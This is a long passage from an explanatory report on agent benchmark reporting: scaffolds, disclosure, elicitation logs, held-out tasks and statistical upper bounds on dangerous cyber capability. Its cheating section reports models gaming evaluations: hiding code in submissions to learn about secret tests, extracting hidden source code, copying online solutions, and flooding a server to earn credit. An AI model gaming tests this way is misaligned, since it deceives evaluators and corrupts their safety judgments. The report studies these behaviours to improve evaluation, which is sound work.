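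Broken runs can change a finding as well as a score. During Starace's experiment, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own published software couldn't read, and the attempt failed. These failures mainly affected Opus and Sonnet on the harder questions with the two more structured scaffolds. Starace published the results both ways, and the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points with the failed attempts counted as wrong and 28 with them left out. The 14-point gap reflects what a user would have experienced at the time, but the 28-point gap is probably a better guide to the scaffolds themselves, as long as the crashes didn't fall mostly on the hardest questions.

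### Cheating and METR's three answers

METR had an even larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model tested with METR's ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

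The table shows Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate under three rules for cheating.

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule rests on a doubtful assumption. If cheating counts as failure, METR treats Sol as unable to do any task on which it cheated, though it might have managed some of them honestly. If cheating counts as success, the result measures how often Sol can satisfy the grader, even without doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this strong, which is why the interval is so wide.

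The choice also affects Sol's rank. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is more than twenty times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

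Less dramatic cheating is easy to miss. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its past agent evaluations and had people confirm each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 in one. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a competitor's write-up, searched it for text in the format of the challenge's secret string and submitted the match. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix.

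Other agents fooled the grader. In one task on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data, which also took the server offline and earned credit for the task.

These cases affect some scores much more than others. Two false successes among SWE-bench Verified's 498 tasks add 0.4 points, while one in CAISI's 15-task version of CVE-Bench adds nearly 7 points. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model whose logs it searched for attempts to guess the secret string had tried this on at least one Cybench task, and none had succeeded.

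Blocking the internet would have prevented the online lookups, but CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified because the agents needed to install software. Testers can often supply that software in advance or allow access to only a short list of sites. They should also publish what they told the agent about forbidden methods. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so two laboratories with different instructions could measure different cheating rates for the same model.

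Counting cheating separately also preserves evidence that safety evaluators can use. An agent that extracts hidden source code from a test system shows some skill at accessing material its testers meant to withhold, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the program.

### How much reports disclose now

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two published scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed but still couldn't tell which score to cite.

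They then audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question sets. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed five things: the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the others. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of its runs or a digest for its environment image.

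One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the decisions were debatable. The SWE-bench paper got 0 for its scaffold because it tested models without one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked this as not applicable, which would have raised the paper's average. The audit also covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them several years old, so it provides little evidence of how companies report results today.

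Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at far more results in much less depth. They combined existing databases into a public record of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models across all kinds of benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the token limit. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports included these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers' reports never did.

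For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers can rarely compare two sources. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Software collected most of this data and probably missed some settings that the original reports mentioned. The true gaps in disclosure may therefore be smaller, although McFadyen and colleagues' survey of published scores found a similar gap for token budgets.

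Published scores can also change without explanation. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch because the settings and grading are still changing. He suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A dated list of changes at the end of a report would provide this information and take almost no effort.

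### Secrecy, misuse and disclosure in tiers

Companies have a commercial reason to keep scaffolds secret. TNW notes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell them as products, and Kapoor argues that model developers can gain an advantage by training their models to work with their own scaffolds. A company that publishes its prompts and code gives competitors some of its development work.

Disclosure also risks misuse, because the logs of a successful hacking evaluation contain working attacks and a scaffold tuned for break-ins would directly help an attacker. Even harmless logs can spoil a benchmark if the answers end up in training data, which is why the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* publishes its complete logs in encrypted form. Anyone can download the decryption script, so the encryption stops automated collection but wouldn't stop a person looking for an attack.

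These objections apply to only a few rows of the table of settings. A company can't plausibly cite trade secrecy as its reason for withholding the model version, the dates, the reasoning setting, the retry limit or the counting rules, because they reveal almost nothing about how a scaffold works.

Testers can disclose different things to different readers. The public report would contain the settings that aren't sensitive, the number of runs in each category and hashes of the prompts. Outside assessors who have signed a confidentiality agreement would see the prompts, the scaffold and the ordinary logs. Working attacks would go only to the few people who need them to check a result, such as staff at a government institute.

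When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR supports sharing technical details in confidence and reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

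Tiered disclosure requires readers to trust an assessor whom the company can silence. An agreement that lets the assessor publish any conclusions it reaches, and lets the company remove only technical secrets, would fix much of this problem. Without such an agreement, assessors can at least state who reviewed the report and what that reviewer could block, as METR did.

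## Recording elicitation effort and keeping test tasks held out

Even a complete description of a scaffold doesn't show how much work went into it. One team may have written its prompt in an afternoon, while another spent three weeks trying 20 versions and kept the one that scored highest. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means bringing out a trained model's best performance through better prompts, scaffolds and tools or through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Without a record of it, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a hurried team, or whether a high score would carry over to new tasks.

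### Spending before the test and during it

A token cap on each run doesn't cover what the agent's makers spent preparing it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of research on tools and reusable skills for agents, separates preparation costs from the marginal cost of each use. A firm that builds its own agent pays both, while someone who downloads a finished scaffold pays only for use. Once the makers publish a scaffold, the cost of tuning it therefore no longer keeps the capability from a poorly funded attacker.

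A single improvement to an agent can require both more preparation and more tokens in every run. In an experiment on GPT-4, METR (2024) built an agent that generates eight possible actions at every step and takes the one a second model rates highest. In preparation, METR trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings. That model also rates actions during every run, which roughly doubles the tokens used for a given number of steps. A report that attributed this agent's higher score only to better design would leave out the additional tokens.

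### What to put in the log

An elicitation log for an invented project could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| People | Two engineers, 120 hours in total; one has worked in computer security |
| Configurations | 20 tried on 50 tasks each, with all 20 scores |
| Development compute | 1,000 runs, 600 million tokens, $1,200 |
| Access to the model | Three weeks through the supplier's public service; no fine-tuning; safeguards on |
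| Help built into the scaffold | A list of useful techniques, but no scripted steps |
| Gain per round | Best score so far after each five configurations: 58%, 60%, 62%, 64% |

Most of this is easy to record if the team starts on the first day. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, published similar guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Best Practice* says they should record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how it affected the results, as well as the settings they discarded. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, though it says its practices apply to many of them.

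Hours worked are the least reliable entry in the log, because a team that starts from a mature scaffold benefits from years of other people's work, and software can now do much of the tuning. *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a system discussed below, revises a scaffold automatically, so its log might show few hours and a lot of compute. Recording both hours and compute makes such projects comparable with manual ones.

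An evaluator's access to a model limits what elicitation effort can achieve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training. It thought that full access to the model's weights, which someone who stole them would have, might give substantially better results.

The help built into a scaffold matters because the people who built it may have solved part of the task for the agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that the same model produced working methods for choosing training data with a strong scaffold but only plans with a weak one. It recommends reporting results at several levels of help, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline. An agent that succeeds only with the pipeline can carry out a method but hasn't shown that it can find one.

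### How 20 tries turn 50% into 63%

The gains in the invented log look like steady progress with diminishing returns. They could also be pure luck. Suppose all 20 configurations are equally good and would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. A score on 50 tasks then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points

The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best configuration will score about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1 = 63%. The best score so far would average 58% after 5 configurations, 61% after 10, 62% after 15 and 63% after 20, much like the log, even though nothing had improved.

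This is the winner's curse described in the section on frontiers, but here it happens inside one team, before anyone else sees a score. Readers can count the agents on a leaderboard, but they can't tell how many configurations a team discarded unless the team reports the number.

In practice, teams usually try every configuration on the same tasks, which reduces the effect. Almost every configuration solves the easy tasks and almost none solves the hard ones, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. If the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the chance variation between configurations has a standard error of √((1/6)/50), or 5.8 points, and the best of 20 scores about 61%.

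| Configurations tried | Average best score, independent results | Average best score, same 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 57% |
| 20 | 63% | 61% |
| 100 | 68% | 64% |

The reduction is larger when the chances of solving each task are closer to 0% or 100%. If every configuration has a 10% chance on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the other half, the best of 20 scores about 58%. If every task is either always solved or never solved, all 20 get the same score and there is nothing to select. However, sharing tasks doesn't remove the luck in which 50 tasks the team picked, because an easy set raises all 20 scores.

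Subtracting 13 points from the winner's score would usually overcorrect, because real configurations differ and part of the lead is real. Freezing the winner and running it on tasks that weren't used to choose it gives a fairer score, which in the example would average 50%. A result of 50% on 50 new tasks has a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%, which makes the check weak, while 200 tasks narrow the interval to about 43% to 57%.

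Rerunning the winner on the original 50 tasks would remove the luck of the first run but not the effect of any tuning to those tasks. If an engineer had added a hint about a software library that half of the tasks use, the hint would help again. The team can also use the new tasks for only one test. If the winner scores 50% and the team then tests the runner-up on them too, the held-out tasks have become part of the selection.

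### How many tasks to hold out

The Network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the tasks used for the final result. It recommends splitting a benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

Those percentages suit question sets with thousands of items better than they suit agent benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so holding out 30% would leave 13 for the final score, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks is usually what matters. If a benchmark is small, testers could tune on a different one that covers similar work and keep the whole small benchmark for the final test.

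### What the held-out tasks have to be

Held-out tasks can also be too similar to the development tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is claimed to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those used to build it. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had the kind of held-out tasks its level requires.

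| Level | Example of what the agent should do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solve US grade-school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Book flights, even if the website changes | The same job under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Do any job on the web | Different jobs | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Browse the web and control robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

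Kapoor and colleagues found that only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose makers had only planned one. Seven had no held-out tasks and no sign of a plan to add any. In many cases, the researchers had to guess which level of generality the benchmark's makers intended.

Their main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. In 2024 the leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, STeP found a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. That stops working if the site changes its address format, and it is useless on other sites. An agent may need a dozen such procedures for one task. If each still works 95% of the time after a redesign, all 12 will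 work only about 54% of the time.

STeP's developers aimed to build procedures for tasks known in advance, so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But a firm could read 35.8% as the agent's success rate on websites in general, and the agent would have scored much lower on unfamiliar sites. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark makers should prevent such shortcuts, because that is easier than checking every agent for them, and should consider keeping the held-out tasks secret.

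Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2024. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) checked ten benchmarks against a broader list of requirements and found that none met every criterion for reporting, but it doesn't give a comparable figure for held-out sets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 11 of the 13 scaffolds on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had run on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard provides no evidence of how well those 11 work in another domain.

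Overfitting isn't inevitable, however. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested three agents on one public case from each of 41 families of electrical engineering problems, then on new cases generated from a secret seed. The agents' average scores rose slightly, from 0.951–0.973 to 0.973–1.000, so they had evidently not just memorized the public answers. But the new cases came from the same 41 families, which makes this a distribution-specific held-out set. It can't show how the agents would do on an unfamiliar family, and with scores so near the maximum, it could hardly have revealed a small advantage on the new cases.

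### Which failures to fix

Once the tasks are split, a team has to decide which failures to work on and when to stop. The guidelines that METR (2024) wrote for testing dangerous capabilities sort failures into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | During development | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the agent refuses | Fix all of them | Fix them here too |
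| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix them | Leave them |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix them without fitting the development tasks too closely | Leave them, or treat them all as spurious |

A team can stop developing when it has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all other major types of failure. It can also stop after dealing with the five most important causes of failure if new ones keep appearing.

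METR allows testers to fix spurious failures during the final test, even though this seems to defeat the purpose of holding tasks out. Its guidelines are meant to estimate what somebody could reach with moderate further effort, and a refusal or a formatting bug would hardly stop that person. Testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The last option can overstate what the agent can do, and METR warns that wrongly treating other failures as spurious can do the same. Suppose 50 of 100 final runs succeed and 8 fail spuriously. Counting those 8 as successes gives 58%. Rerunning them after repairs gives about 54% if they succeed about as often as the other 92. A report should also include the score before any repairs, in this case 50%, because a buyer needs that figure.

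METR has several checks against abuse. A third party can read the failed runs and confirm that the team classified them properly. Discarding or rerunning tests must not lower the score, which matters when a company wants its model to look safe. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones suggests overfitting. In that case, the team should try a less heavily tuned agent on the final tasks.

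METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to hide its abilities unless given a certain password. This is one of the few checks with a known right answer, because if the elicitation works, the locked model should score the same as it would without the lock.

At the end, the team declares that it knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR wants another team to test that declaration later by trying to improve performance. When METR published the guidelines, it had not used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that its three types behave as described, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

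UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is less specific about failures and focuses more on experimental design. It tells researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material from leaking into development. Researchers report unsuccessful techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI also relates elicitation to kinds of attacker that differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. An evaluation log could use the same categories. For example, 120 hours of work by two engineers might represent a small criminal group reasonably well but a state agency badly.

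### How much elicitation has added

The measured gains range from nothing to about 30 points, and most of the difference seems to come from the starting point.

Some recent gains depend on how the comparison agent was set up. Zhang describes work by Hajimiri and colleagues on web agents that learn reusable routines while working. When the researchers gave a plain agent 15 steps instead of 10 and trimmed the page descriptions it read, the learning agents' advantage often disappeared. The plain agent still used fewer tokens on most tasks.

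*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, reports better results for Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that started with an agent limited to a command line and repeatedly revised the agent's scaffold. It reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, new tools 3.3 and changes to the software between the model and its tools 2.2, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. The improved scaffold also worked with four families of models, which suggests that it wasn't fitted to just one. But *Harness Engineering* also cites a score of about 74% for Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a deliberately minimal scaffold, so a strong model may need little help on this benchmark.

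That would fit METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), described in the previous section. Products that companies had optimized for their own models did no better than METR's general scaffolds, and METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other models either.

*ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software bugs. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs, but at least one of the five solved 184, and all five solved only 52. *ReCreate* concludes that scaffolds designed by people limit what a model can do. Part of the gap between 147 and 184 must come from retrying, though, since five attempts with the best scaffold would also have solved more than 147. Either way, the score of the best configuration a team has tried is a poor estimate of the most the model can do.

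Elicitation produces the largest gains when the starting point is weak. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR's 2024 experiment used 195 tasks that had played no part in building the agents, with up to 500,000 tokens for each task. The raw GPT-4 model, before OpenAI's further training, solved about 5%. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR's own work on tools, prompts and the rating model raised this to 38%, though that gain could have been due to chance.

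METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model much once it has been competently trained as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had tried few techniques. The estimated 25-point gain from OpenAI's training is probably too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

### Equal effort or best effort

If a team spends three weeks tuning one model and an afternoon on another, it can't tell which is better. METR acknowledges a mild version of this problem in the 2024 experiment. It developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5, so it may have overestimated the gap between the two models. According to Starace, METR's later work on time horizons included two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two models and less for the others.

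*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that comparing models requires a shared scaffold, or at least scaffolds that do the same thing. If testers optimize each model's scaffold separately, they are comparing agent systems rather than models. But a shared scaffold can still favour one model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, METR's other scaffold.

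The Network is more flexible. It says marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the purpose is to find out what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model. Ndzomga found that rankings are more stable than scores when the scaffold changes, which is somewhat reassuring for those who only need a ranking. There are exceptions, such as the two Claude models that swapped places on CORE-Bench.

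Equal hours don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two models both start at 40%, and each gets two weeks of tuning. These are their scores on tasks that nobody used for tuning:

| | Start | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 52% | 53% |
| Model B | 40% | 45% | 51% |

Model A scores 2 points higher than Model B with equal effort. But Model A gained only 1 point in the second week, while Model B gained 6 and might well overtake it in a third week. Model B's score is like the budget-censored scores described earlier, except that the testers ran out of development time instead of tokens.

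For comparing models, the best compromise is probably to spend equal effort on each and show the gain per round, alongside a result from one shared scaffold. Reuel and colleagues already ask evaluators, in their reporting template, how they controlled for differences in effort. For a claim about the most a dangerous model could do, the team should keep working on Model B regardless of Model A's result.

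### Does recorded effort predict later results?

A log would be most useful if readers could use it to estimate how much more a later team could achieve. They almost certainly can't do that from hours alone. Claude Code and Codex took far more work to develop than METR's general scaffolds, but did not measurably outperform them on METR's tasks. Readers also could not have predicted from the hours spent on the original scaffolds that OpenAI would nearly triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, or that Carlini would nearly double Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by using an existing product.

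The list of remaining failures may be a better guide to whether more elicitation would help than a small gain in the last round, which may only mean that the team had run out of ideas. Under METR's guidelines, Sol's loss of its reasoning after every action would probably count as a spurious failure, and someone reading the runs could have suspected that a simple fix would help a lot. A quick improvement is less likely if most failures involve technical ideas the model doesn't understand.

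Attempts to forecast these gains in general have made little progress. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, starts from compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without the enhancement. UK AISI cites research that puts the gains from elicitation at 5 to 20 times. Eli and Joel describe their forecasting as unfinished and say it involves a lot of guesswork. AISI also hopes to use elicitation on today's models to predict what future ones will do, but it presents this as an area of interest and gives no results.

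Published research can lag far behind the best available set-ups. Starace cites Gringras and Salahshoor's (2026) audit of 4,766 papers, which found a median gap of 10.85 points to the frontier at the time of evaluation, measured on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The audit concerns reporting practices across the literature, so it doesn't show how much any one model would gain from more tuning.

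METR's proposal for a second team could settle the question if enough evaluators adopted it. Before publishing, the first team would predict how much a new team could improve on its result in, say, two weeks with the same access. The second team would receive the log and the development tasks, and both teams' agents would run once on the same held-out tasks. After a dozen trials, evaluators could see whether hours spent, the last round's gain or the list of failures best predicted the improvement. They could also use the measured improvements to set a safety margin for later elicitation. Each trial would take two more weeks of skilled work, which is easier to justify for a model near a danger threshold than for an ordinary leaderboard entry.

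## Stating an upper bound on dangerous capability

A single success proves that an agent can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it with the scaffold, budget and attempts it was given. Evaluators deciding whether a model is safe to release often have a long list of failures and need to know what someone else could achieve with the same model. The failures can support an upper bound on that, but only for a particular kind of attacker with a stated budget, and only for a limited time.

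### How much a failure tells testers

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. One genuine success shows that it can. If they fail, the remaining chance depends on how good they are at finding such capabilities. A team that would find the capability 90% of the time, if it existed, can lower its estimate to about 9%, while a hurried team that would find it only 30% of the time can lower its estimate only to about 41%.

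Nobody knows these detection rates for a real model. One way to estimate them is to use password-locked models, described in the previous section, which *The Elicitation Game* used to compare elicitation techniques. But a technique that finds an artificially hidden skill may still miss a skill that nobody knew about.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the most a model can do. Its main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and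 100% with several attempts.

Ordinary error bars would not have shown that a score of 71% was possible. If testers had measured the 5% on 100 attempts, the 95% interval would have ended at about 11%. More attempts with the old scaffold would have narrowed the interval without bringing it any closer to 71%.

Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from what they read during a task. A model that is partly competent at each component of an attack might learn the rest while attempting it, so testers can't rule out the whole attack just because the model fails at some parts.

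### When failures can support a ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart allow for one exception. To assess misuse by people, evaluators only have to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do. If the evaluators are better at this than the attackers, their failure to elicit a dangerous capability is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. However, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats or underestimating the models.

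*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, develops this exception into a method. The developer tests the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the likely attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, since it probably has more people and more skill. But no test team could match the whole machine-learning research community, which can keep improving a published model for years.

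The online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* contains a similar disagreement. One participant doubts that testing could show that a model is incapable of something under all future elicitation techniques, and expects safety claims to rest on probabilities that experts have "vibed out". Another concedes that strict guarantees are impossible but defends probabilistic ones. Evaluators would record what they had spent on elicitation, predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much would achieve, and act if the 95% upper limit of the prediction crossed a danger threshold.

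Everyone here accepts that testing can't prove that a model will never do something, but they disagree about whether a probabilistic bound is good enough to act on. It probably is for poorly resourced attackers, if the test team is clearly more capable than they are. It is much harder to defend for a state agency, because its abilities are classified.

### What 100 failures can rule out

Suppose an agent makes 100 independent attempts at a break-in and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

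(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

For a large number of attempts n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A deployer can retry, so the overall chance of success can be much higher than the 3% chance per attempt. If p is at its upper bound, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/100).

| Attempts by the deployer | Upper bound on the chance of at least one success |
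|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

These figures are the highest chances of success consistent with the 100 failures, and the agent's true chance may be zero. To lower the bound for 50 attempts to 5%, testers would need about 2,900 failures in a row, or roughly 58 times as many attempts as the deployer makes.

Testers can also state this result in dollars. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a low success rate can look like inability even when an attacker could easily afford enough attempts to succeed. If each of the 100 failed attempts cost $10, the testers spent $1,000 and can say with 95% confidence that a success costs at least $339 on average. In general, testers who see no successes can say with the same confidence that the average cost per success is at least about a third of what they spent. To show that a break-in costs at least $10,000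 on average, they would have to spend about $30,000 without seeing one.

Spreading the attempts over several tasks weakens the bound for each task. With five failures on each of 20 tasks, the average chance of success is still at most about 3%, but the five failures on any single task are consistent with a chance of up to 45%. This matters because an attacker may need only one weak target.

Like pass@k, the calculation assumes independent attempts. If a broken tool would have stopped the agent every time, 100 attempts are no more informative than one. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every success and that the attempts resemble the deployer's. If an attacker reads a failed run and changes the instructions before the next one, p may rise from one attempt to the next.

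The value of p applies to one combination of model, scaffold, budget and task. A new scaffold has a new p, and the old failures put no statistical limit on it. Extending the bound to untested scaffolds requires a separate argument about how much they are likely to help.

### Describing the determined deployer

The first step towards a conditional bound is to describe the person or group it covers. This invented example is for a model that might help people break into small company networks:

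| Item | Example entry | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1,000 of model use per target | How far the capability curve has to extend |
| Skill | Three people who can install published hacking tools but not write their own | How skilled the test team has to be |
| Time | One month | How much tuning the team has to try |
| Model access | The public paid service, without fine-tuning or the model's weights | Which changes to the model the team has to test |
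| Retries | Unlimited on a practice copy, one on each real network | Whether to use pass@1 or pass@k |

The spending limit behind an upper bound needs a justification. Cerruti (2026) argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that attackers will spend heavily when the potential payoff justifies it. They may generate many variants of a prompt or use other models to improve the attack. When a break-in is worth $20,000 to a criminal group, a limit of $1,000 per target is credible only if the group can't raise more or doesn't expect more spending to help.

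*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of environment. In a stateful one, the attacker can't undo what has happened. For example, a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords. In a non-stateful one, such as a program the attacker has downloaded, every attempt can start from the same point. Given the 100 failures above, an attacker with one attempt at a stateful target has at most a 3% chance of success, while one who can make 50 attempts at a non-stateful target may have up to a 78% chance. But an attacker can also get 50 attempts at stateful targets by trying 50 similar companies once each.

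An attacker's access to the model can matter more than their money. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary of the same research, warns that attackers can do much more when a supplier offers fine-tuning or allows repeated queries. If the weights are public or stolen, attackers can change the model, and evaluators lose most of their advantage. An upper bound for users of a paid service therefore also depends on the supplier's security.

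A supplier might also be able to enforce the budget in the table by limiting what each customer can spend. The budget would then be more than an assumption, as long as attackers couldn't open more accounts, but the limit wouldn't apply to anyone running a downloaded model. AI governance has concentrated on the computation used in training, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is one of the main works on what growing inference compute means for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that limits based on training compute are useful as a first screen but not sufficient alone. It sorts ways of governing the use of models into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to being practical.

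### Testing near the deployer's budget

Once the budget is set, testers should spend as much of it as they can in the ways the deployer would. Wei and colleagues showed how much testers can achieve with even a small budget. They tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 security challenges from a competition for high-school students. They limited themselves to eight hours on one H100 graphics processor or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. The agent had to improve without outside help or a stronger model, using only feedback on whether it had solved a challenge.

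They tried five methods:

- repeating the task from scratch
- allowing more rounds of interaction in each run
- having the model write a hint for its next attempt after reading its last failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow

Before these changes, the agent solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the prompt after each failure, improved on this by more than 40%, which implies a score above 81%. Part of the gain came from having more attempts, which a real attacker can use only where retries are possible. Rewriting the prompt also did better than plain repetition, so a pass@k score from identical attempts can underestimate what an attacker who learns between attempts can do.

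Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs improved the agent. Training for twice as long raised its single-attempt score on the development tasks but made its answers less varied, so it did worse when it had many attempts. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign took much more compute than rewriting prompts. For a small budget, Wei and colleagues therefore see changes made during the attack as the main risk, which are mostly possible in non-stateful environments.

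The paper compares its test with seven earlier ones, including evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of these used repeated attempts and two varied the number of rounds, but none tried the other three methods. The paper recommends at least raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and showing in the report that it has stopped.

This was a small experiment with an old model and easy challenges, so its 40% can't serve as a standard correction for current agents. But it shows that the test team has to match the deployer's methods as well as its spending.

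Evaluators also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse (the section on disclosure explains why). *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that even a model trained only to be helpful may hold back on harmful tasks, so evaluators should read the model's failed runs and fine-tune it for the dangerous task if necessary.

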